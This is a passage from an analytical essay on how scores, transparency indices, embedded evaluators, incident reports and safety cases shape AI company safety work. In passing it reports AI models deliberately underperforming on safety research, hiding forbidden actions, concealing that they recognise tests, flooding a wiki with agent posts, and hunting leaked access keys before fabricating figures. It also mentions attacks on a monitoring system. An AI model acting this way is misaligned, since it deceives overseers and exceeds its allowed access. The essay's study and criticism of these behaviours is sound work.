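Other questions are harder to delegate this way, such as whether a safety technique will still work on a more capable model. Frmsaul argues that automation could free people to work on these questions, and to decide which dangers to study and which metrics are worth improving.

Suppose a project needs 50 days of scored work and 50 days of unscored work. If AI systems cut the scored part to 5 days of a researcher's time, the project takes 55 days, and the unscored share rises from half to 91 per cent. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the two kinds of work should also compete less for attention if different workers do them.

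But a company could use the 45 days it saved to start nine more scored projects. It might do so if managers judged the team by its number of results, or if AI systems produced so many results that people spent their days checking them. Computing power could also become scarcer than staff time, and then scored and unscored work would compete again.

Frmsaul wants a large public benchmark of how well AI systems do safety research, so that companies would compete for the best score. This could quickly make the systems better at safety research, but it would also increase the reward for research that a benchmark can measure. An interview with Wei Dai by Forethought, a research organisation, covers a related worry, that AI systems' philosophical and strategic judgement will lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people will be left with the work that AI helps them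 with least.

A benchmark could also help reveal when a model does poor research on purpose. Frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. This would be harder to detect on tasks without a checkable result, which is a good reason to keep people working on them.

### Two interpretability teams change course

Anthropic's interpretability team is a useful test case because no single number captures its former main aim, a full understanding of how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus over the past year to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

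Lindsey gave several reasons. Anthropic needed interpretability to catch and explain misbehaviour in its current models, some of which had attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Staff also feared that reading a model's written reasoning would reveal less in future, because Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve more problems than earlier models without writing its reasoning down. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was working better.

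The lack of a score for full understanding is not among these reasons. Some of the new work is also hard to score, such as investigating why a model misbehaved and explaining the cause to the public, and the team will continue some basic science. A short deadline favours work that people can soon check for success, so measurement may have influenced the decision indirectly. But urgent need and slow progress would be enough to explain the decision.

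Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, and measurement was part of its argument for doing so. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that they stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now judge progress by "proxy tasks", practical tests that stand in for the real goal. They call the real goal a North Star, whereas Ali and colleagues' interviewees used that term for the metric itself. They warn that Goodhart's law applies, and give the example of a lie detector that would pass its test but miss strategic deception, because it catches only models that openly admit to lying.

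The DeepMind team's earlier work had been scored too. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a model's internal activity into separate concepts. It compared versions by how accurately they could reconstruct that activity from a few concepts at a time. Accuracy improved, but the researchers could not say how much error was acceptable or what a lower error meant for understanding the model. The tools often gave disappointing results on practical tasks. For instance, classifiers built with them mostly did not handle unfamiliar data any better. So DeepMind replaced a measure from which it had learned little with tests closer to what it wanted, rather than simply abandoning unscored work for scored work.

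Interpretability can also make other scores more trustworthy. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. According to Nanda and colleagues, a highly incomplete understanding of the model was enough to do this. Here interpretability and scored testing helped each other, as in the bottom row of the multitask table.

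Some critics still think the new approach will drive out the old one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field cannot pursue both understanding and better metrics, because work on metrics will displace work on understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that a demand for visible benefits within ten years might have excluded Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Both arguments concern what may happen, and neither provides evidence that researchers have stopped doing the older work.

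Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an example of what the critics worry about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the description to be true or even readable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the tool can invent thoughts the model never had. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. The descriptions also revealed cases, supported by other methods, in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested and did not say so. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to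 be a main line of defence.

The researchers tested the tool partly on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to have little incentive to study such models. Nanda and colleagues explain that one attraction of these models is that researchers know what they planted in them and can check whether a method finds it. Being able to score methods this way may have drawn researchers to a neglected subject.

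Researchers disagree about how hard it is to fully understand a model, so it is unclear how far difficulty explains the retreat from that goal. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest model his colleagues at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They tried hard to understand one with 432 and failed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is far more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Understanding most neurons one by one is a lower standard than Hilton's, which requires an account of the whole network.

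## Scoring AI companies on transparency and accountability

Counts of published papers miss whatever a company keeps to itself. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to measure this secrecy directly, by giving AI companies a transparency score out of 100. If companies neglect transparency because it has no score, they should neglect it less once it has one. The researchers hoped for this effect. They wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they wanted to encourage developers to share more, as well as to track changes over time. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.)

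### How an answer earns a point

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

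In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to write a report answering every question, which lets companies disclose information they hadn't published before. Seven of the 13 companies scored in 2025 wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six with help from an AI agent.

Two researchers mark each answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 marks and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its marks, and emails and meetings often followed. On average, companies clarified or corrected 19 answers and gained almost 10 points. The researchers made the final decision on the marks.

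One indicator is whether a company discloses what its model cost to build. IBM earned the point by reporting that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final pretraining run, and later training and experiments. Writer, a start-up that sells AI to businesses, also earned it, with a figure of $7 million to $8 million. Google replied that a total would expose highly confidential business information, and it scored zero, as did the other ten companies. A company earns the point for giving a specific answer, and nobody audits its accounts, so a wrong figure could earn it too.

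### The scores since 2023

The table shows every company in the 2025 edition, with its earlier scores where it has them.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
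| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score that year | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Number of companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The average score can change because companies disclose more or less, because the questions change, or because the researchers score different companies. It rose in 2024 mostly because companies disclosed more. The questions stayed the same, and the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, close to the overall rise of 21. According to Wan and colleagues, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators that year. Some of the remaining gain may have come from information that was already public but the researchers had missed in 2023. When they tried out the AI agent in 2025, it found information that people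 had overlooked on about 13 indicators per company.

The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the set of companies changed. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell 6 points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points come from the change in companies. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

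The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers had revised the other 36, often to make them stricter. This could lower a company's score without any change in its behaviour. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 earned half of the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although critics complained that OpenAI had published nothing substantial about how it made GPT-4. In 2025, under the new indicators, OpenAI earned none of the points for information about its model. OpenAI may have been equally secretive in both years, and the 2025 score may reflect that more accurately.

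A fourth explanation is that some companies stopped writing their own reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote theirs in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports written by the researchers tend to score about half as high. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Their average changed little because IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points while the other five lost a combined 60.

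Some companies did become more secretive, disclosing less in answer to the same questions. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in 2024, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. Meta still gave the type of chips it used, but no longer the number. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the developers contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30 per cent in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Transparency at the leading companies therefore probably fell in 2025, but by much less than 17 points.

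### What companies published because someone asked

The new information in the 2024 reports is the best evidence that scoring can increase transparency. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that the index, together with other pressures, drives improvement. At AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, about half of the points came from newly published information. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

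Something similar happened with security in 2025. Most leading American developers had promised the Biden administration to protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that made this promise had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their precautions, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure how much the index contributed.

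In 2025 the researchers also showed companies what a good answer looked like by supplying an example for each indicator, and IBM copied the format almost every time. This made its answers easier to compare with the criteria. Law schools similarly learned to report what U.S. News counted. Copying the format is not gaming if the facts in the answers are real, and IBM disclosed six things that no other company did.

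Companies also earned points for answers that gave outsiders little information. Under the original rules, a company could score by describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation". The researchers have since closed that loophole by asking which abilities the company specifically trained for, but the 2025 rules contain another. A company can earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it, and generally also by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Writer earned every point for data on how people use its model and IBM earned 80 per cent of them, yet no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Both companies had explained that they lack key information because their business customers hold it. That answer is honest and shows outsiders whom to ask next, but a reader who saw only Writer's 100 per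 cent would expect to learn how people use the model.

### The dispute over what transparency is

Some researchers who build open models thought the index would do harm. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and Biderman, 2023) mainly objects that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. The article, which the open research group EleutherAI also published, cites Goodhart's law and calls the index a mostly "pay-to-win game", in which a company hires staff to write something about every item on the checklist. In 2023, 82 indicators were each satisfied by at least one developer, so a company could in principle score 82 by copying what others already did.

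Lambert and colleagues' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model. They found that the index had denied it points for information in its published paper, and for not describing policies on user data that its makers did not collect. They calculated a corrected score of 85. They had a stake in the result, since they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had.

Lambert and colleagues also objected that releasing a model's weights and training data counted for only three points out of 100. The index's researchers replied that releasing weights earned points on six indicators. Lambert and colleagues answered that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret, had earned five of those six. In response to the charge about user data, the researchers said they would award the points to any developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. They defended the index's broad scope, saying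 they wanted to cover a model's effects on the world as well as how a company built it.

Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides' different purposes. A scientist who wants to reproduce a model needs its data and code, and can do little with a policy on banned users. A hospital choosing a chatbot may need the policy and have little use for the data and code. Because the index adds both kinds of information into one score, a company can make up for secrecy about its data by publishing more policies. The 2025 edition addressed some of the criticism by requiring a company to publish its code and prompts before its tests count as reproducible by outsiders. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did so for tests of ability.

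The prediction that wealthy companies would use their money to get high scores has not come true so far. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, came second and third in 2025. Google came fifth, Amazon sixth and Meta ninth, though all three could easily have afforded the staff. Companies that engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, but the richest companies chose not to make that effort.

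The Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies it scores, and one of the researchers took a job at Google after the team had finalised the 2025 scores. Wan and colleagues disclose these links and say the partnerships did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this, because the researchers publish each company's answers alongside its scores.

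### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement rather than yes-or-no questions, which can show whether a policy exists but not whether it is any good. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, collects evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then grade each company from A to F in six domains, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The index publishes the average grades but keeps each expert's own grades confidential. The experts also give written reasons and recommendations.

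These grades are from July 2026 and use evidence up to 3 June. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
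| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Eight of these companies had also received grades in December 2025. Since then, Meta had risen from D to D+, four companies (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) had fallen, and the other three had not changed. Small changes in grade can mean very little. The Future of Life Institute converts grades to numbers, and OpenAI's 2.28 was just below the 2.3 for a C+.

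Eight of the nine companies did better on information sharing than on governance and accountability, and Meta got the same grade in both. The experts found companies more willing to publish documents than to accept checks on their decisions.

There is little evidence that companies respond to these grades. The institute designed its survey partly to learn about whistleblower protection, and the experts recommend that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek each establish and publicise a policy on it. But the institute does not claim that its grades led any company to adopt a policy. It does report that five companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, which suggests that the law was the stronger influence. Bad publicity has had no obvious effect either. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received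 some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. Seven months later, all three got an F in that category.

Companies with better grades have also got worse by the experts' standards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

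The panel's method has its own weaknesses. Outsiders cannot recalculate a grade, because the experts choose their own weights. Several of the experts are prominent campaigners for stricter control of AI, and averaging seven opinions limits the influence of any one expert but not of a view they all share. An overall grade can also hide a serious concern. Anthropic came first, yet the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Krishan (2026) writes in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the strike killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the company's system had been used, but that even using it in the strike would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

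### From disclosure to accountability

Accountability requires companies to give reasons and face consequences, and the Transparency Index has brought some progress on reasons. Companies used to leave questions blank, but now they often explain why they don't answer. Google gave specific reasons, such as the risk that details of its training data could help someone poison it. Anthropic gave the same general answer about protecting its competitive position for 27 indicators. Neither company needed a convincing reason, because the researchers can only withhold a point.

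Whistleblowing policies show that a company can disclose its rules without being accountable. The Transparency Index checks whether a company discloses a policy that protects whistleblowers. The AI Safety Index's experts thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. An employee may know what Meta's policy promises and still be afraid to speak. The experts also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and noted that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. More disclosure would make these arrangements easier to see, but would not change who makes the decisions.

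Scores may do more for accountability by influencing the law. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 index informed the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers matched their 2025 questions to the official template for it. From August 2026, regulators can fine a company for an inadequate summary, a penalty the index cannot impose.

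### Why companies keep easy numbers secret

The pattern of what companies withhold suggests that work on scored goals has not taken time or money away from disclosure, so falling transparency does not seem to support the crowding-out claim. Many of the withheld facts are simple quantities, such as the size of the training data or the number of chips, which a company that knows them could publish in minutes. Yet companies earned on average only 15 per cent of the points for the properties of their data and 26 per cent for computing power, compared with 69 per cent for their acceptable use policies, which take far longer to write.

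The index also allows a rough test of rival explanations, because its disclosures are equally easy to score but some are riskier for the company than others. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court. Twelve published tests of their models' abilities, which help sell the models. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and Wan and colleagues point out that such results could expose a company to lawsuits. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, so other developers had a financial reason to say little about their data sources.

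Competition and legal risk only partly explain how much companies disclose, because companies under similar pressures disclose different amounts. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it. Customers may influence that priority. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. These businesses therefore have reason to ask how the model was made. Ordinary chatbot users have less use for such details.

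One small sign of crowding out is that a company that declined to take part in 2025 said its team was too busy to prepare a report, though the staff might have been busy with products rather than scored safety work. A larger problem for the claim is that transparency got a score in 2023, and two years later several leading companies were disclosing less. In the multitask model, a score changes behaviour only through the reward attached to it. The five large American developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished between fourth and ninth in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

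## Countermeasures that do not rest on a single score

The Transparency Index relies only on what companies publish or choose to tell its researchers. An evaluator working inside a company could compare those statements with internal data and ask staff what the statements leave out. In late 2026, two leading AI companies began to let outsiders do this.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. METR's staff see that information and publish their conclusions.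 Anthropic can't veto these reports, but it kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI made a similar announcement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

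Both companies, along with Google and Meta, had already taken part in a pilot that METR reported in May. METR tested their internal models and wrote each company a private report. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version.

| Arrangement | Who publishes | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, May 2026 | METR | Withhold non-public evidence |
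| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR | Require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | The evaluators, with more limited rights | Give less access than METR has |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Each assessor | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

These arrangements offer part of what accountability requires. An evaluator can ask for reasons and tell the public whether they are convincing, but can't impose a penalty or stop a release.

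Evaluators with this kind of access can also find faults that no benchmark covers. METR's *Updates* lists two examples from 2026. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise it had carried out at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

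### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can still withhold. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

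METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

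Readers can still examine METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index, but it doesn't settle the question. Bot Mutiny reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR therefore needed other evidence to interpret the scores, and Anthropic removed much of it from the public version. Redaction can thus leave the public relying on numbers even when the evaluators did not. The removed evidence would not have eliminated all doubt, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

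Access did reveal something readers could not have learned from Anthropic's published documents. The company's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close to a factor of two the company thought it might be.

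METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

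A company could abuse this arrangement by steering evaluators towards favourable evidence or by calling embarrassing facts commercially sensitive. In 2025 METR acknowledged that its review practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Staff with their own access to internal tools are harder to mislead because they can look for evidence that nobody offered them.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

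Evaluators also need employees to feel free to speak to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

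The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI said the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

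Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing what the job seemed to require. Outsiders would need to see the rule and the messages to judge. Whoever is right, other employees may now tell evaluators less. To avoid this, a company could publish its rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, and let the evaluator report when the company punishes someone for talking to evaluators.

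### What access leaves unsettled

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluation produces useful results, now that key companies have promised to allow it. A company may let evaluators in but give them too little time, or show them only what it considers relevant. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outsiders often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

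Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. METR's assessment of Anthropic is hard to repeat because another evaluator would need the same confidential evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, though they can see which important evidence is missing.

Evaluation also needs consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that outside testers can spot problems but can't by themselves change how companies behave. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibility. Without these, she warns, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". She also points to the limits of outside assessment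 in finance and aviation.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports the bill. The requirement would make it harder for a company to end the arrangement after a bad report, but evaluators would still need some way to make the company act on their findings.

### Arguments in writing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. Companies in other dangerous industries already write them.

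A safety case can include evidence that can't be scored, such as an expert's doubts or an investigation of a single failure. It also requires the company to explain why a score is relevant. If OpenAI had needed a safety case for the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, someone would have had to argue in writing that a favourable user trial outweighed the testers' concerns. The company might still have released the update, but a reviewer could have challenged the argument.

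In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in the training of its most advanced models. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to go ahead, so it has a reason to select favorable evidence. The case therefore needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it. METR (2026) reviewed a similar document, the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because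 of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic therefore still relied on weak measurement, but its written argument made the weakness easier to find. An outsider who saw only the survey result could not have known how much Anthropic was relying on it. METR published its objections but had no power to make Anthropic withdraw the report, unlike regulators in aviation and nuclear power, who can withhold approval.

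### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports can reveal harm that scores miss, as they did at the Bristol eye clinic. A similar reporting system at an AI company could record behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

OpenAI promised such a system after outsiders uncovered an incident involving its agents. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

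On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six incident reports. Under the process described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security duties can delay the details. An employee who is overruled after calling for disclosure can appeal to senior leaders.

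In one of the six reports, a model trying to retrieve earnings data searched public GitHub repositories for access keys that people had exposed by mistake, and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the data, it made up the figures. A test of whether the answer looked complete might have rewarded the model for this, whereas the report describes how it produced the answer.

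OpenAI's framework favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, but the company still decides which cases qualify. It could keep an awkward case in the slowest category, or conclude that no misalignment had occurred. Outsiders can't easily detect a missing report unless the behaviour leaves traces on the public internet, as it did on the wiki. The first six reports are evidence that OpenAI will publish some unflattering facts, but not that it publishes most of them. The earliest incident they describe happened in October 2025, almost a year before the company reported it.

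Counting such reports would be a poor way to compare companies, because a company that encouraged its staff to speak up would look worse than one that discouraged them.

### Several measures with expiry dates

Numbers are still useful when they are not all combined into a single score. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that measures in AI decay because companies and models adapt to them, and proposes using several separate measures that constrain one another. For example, a company that uses AI to choose job applicants could report how accurately it identifies suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on unfamiliar kinds of applicant. If these results were combined into one score, a gain in accuracy could hide a loss in fairness.

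Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks are one such pair already used in AI testing. A company that reports both can't get good results by making its model refuse everything.

Adding more measures does not protect a goal that none of them covers. The bonus scheme for English family doctors began with 146 indicators, yet some of the care it did not reward still fell below its earlier trend. Readers can also combine separate results into a single score, as U.S. News did with law schools. A company with ten separate scores can advertise only the best three.

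Gasser and colleagues also want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date. In one version, a benchmark would become invalid unless someone showed again that it still measured what it was supposed to. A standing body would look for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, test questions in training data, or scores that rise while results in real use do not improve. It would investigate why a measure had failed before replacing it. Using several evaluators with different incentives would make it harder for any one interest to control the process.

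Expiry dates for tests carry a risk. When the NHS stopped paying doctors for certain activities, recorded care fell. If an AI company dropped a bias benchmark without replacing it, its staff might likewise stop working on bias. This risk is smaller if the company keeps the goal and changes only the test. A company could also misuse an expiry date by calling a test outdated just as its results became embarrassing, so someone outside the company should decide when a test is outdated.

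For decisions that numbers can't settle, Gasser and colleagues propose rules about who takes part and what counts as evidence. For a platform that aims to keep people engaged, they suggest regular reviews by its engineers, independent researchers and affected users. The reviewers would ask who is being harmed and who has standing to raise the question. The platform would then consider its effect on users without first giving it a score. The proposal is conceptual, and Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that existing institutions cannot yet work this way.

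### Tests chosen at random

Companies can concentrate on a published test because they know what it covers. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses what happens if an evaluator keeps its tests private and chooses from them at random.

In a model by Truong and colleagues, society cares about many tasks, each with its own weight, but the evaluator knows only some of them. The company may know others, perhaps from its own safety tests. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, the company gains nothing by improving on tasks outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete.

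Now suppose that the evaluator draws one task at random from its private collection and rewards the model's score on it. The company doesn't know what the collection contains, so it does best by working on everything that might be there. This can include tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

Here μ is the list of weights that society gives the tasks, and π is the company's estimate of how likely the evaluator is to test each one. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task.

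Suppose society gives three tasks weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, while the company expects the evaluator to test them with probabilities of 55, 35 and 10 per cent. The distance is 0.10. If scores run from 0 to 1, so that B is 1, society loses at most 0.4. If the company is sure that the evaluator will never test the third task, and expects 60 and 40 per cent for the others, the distance doubles to 0.20 and the limit rises to 0.8. The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee adds nothing once the distance reaches 0.25.

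The result assumes that the company tries to maximise its expected test score, that the evaluator acts in society's interest, and that every task has a score. The guarantee is useful only if the company's expectations about what will be tested are close to society's priorities. A company that knows about a danger but is confident that nobody will test for it gains no new reason to work on it.

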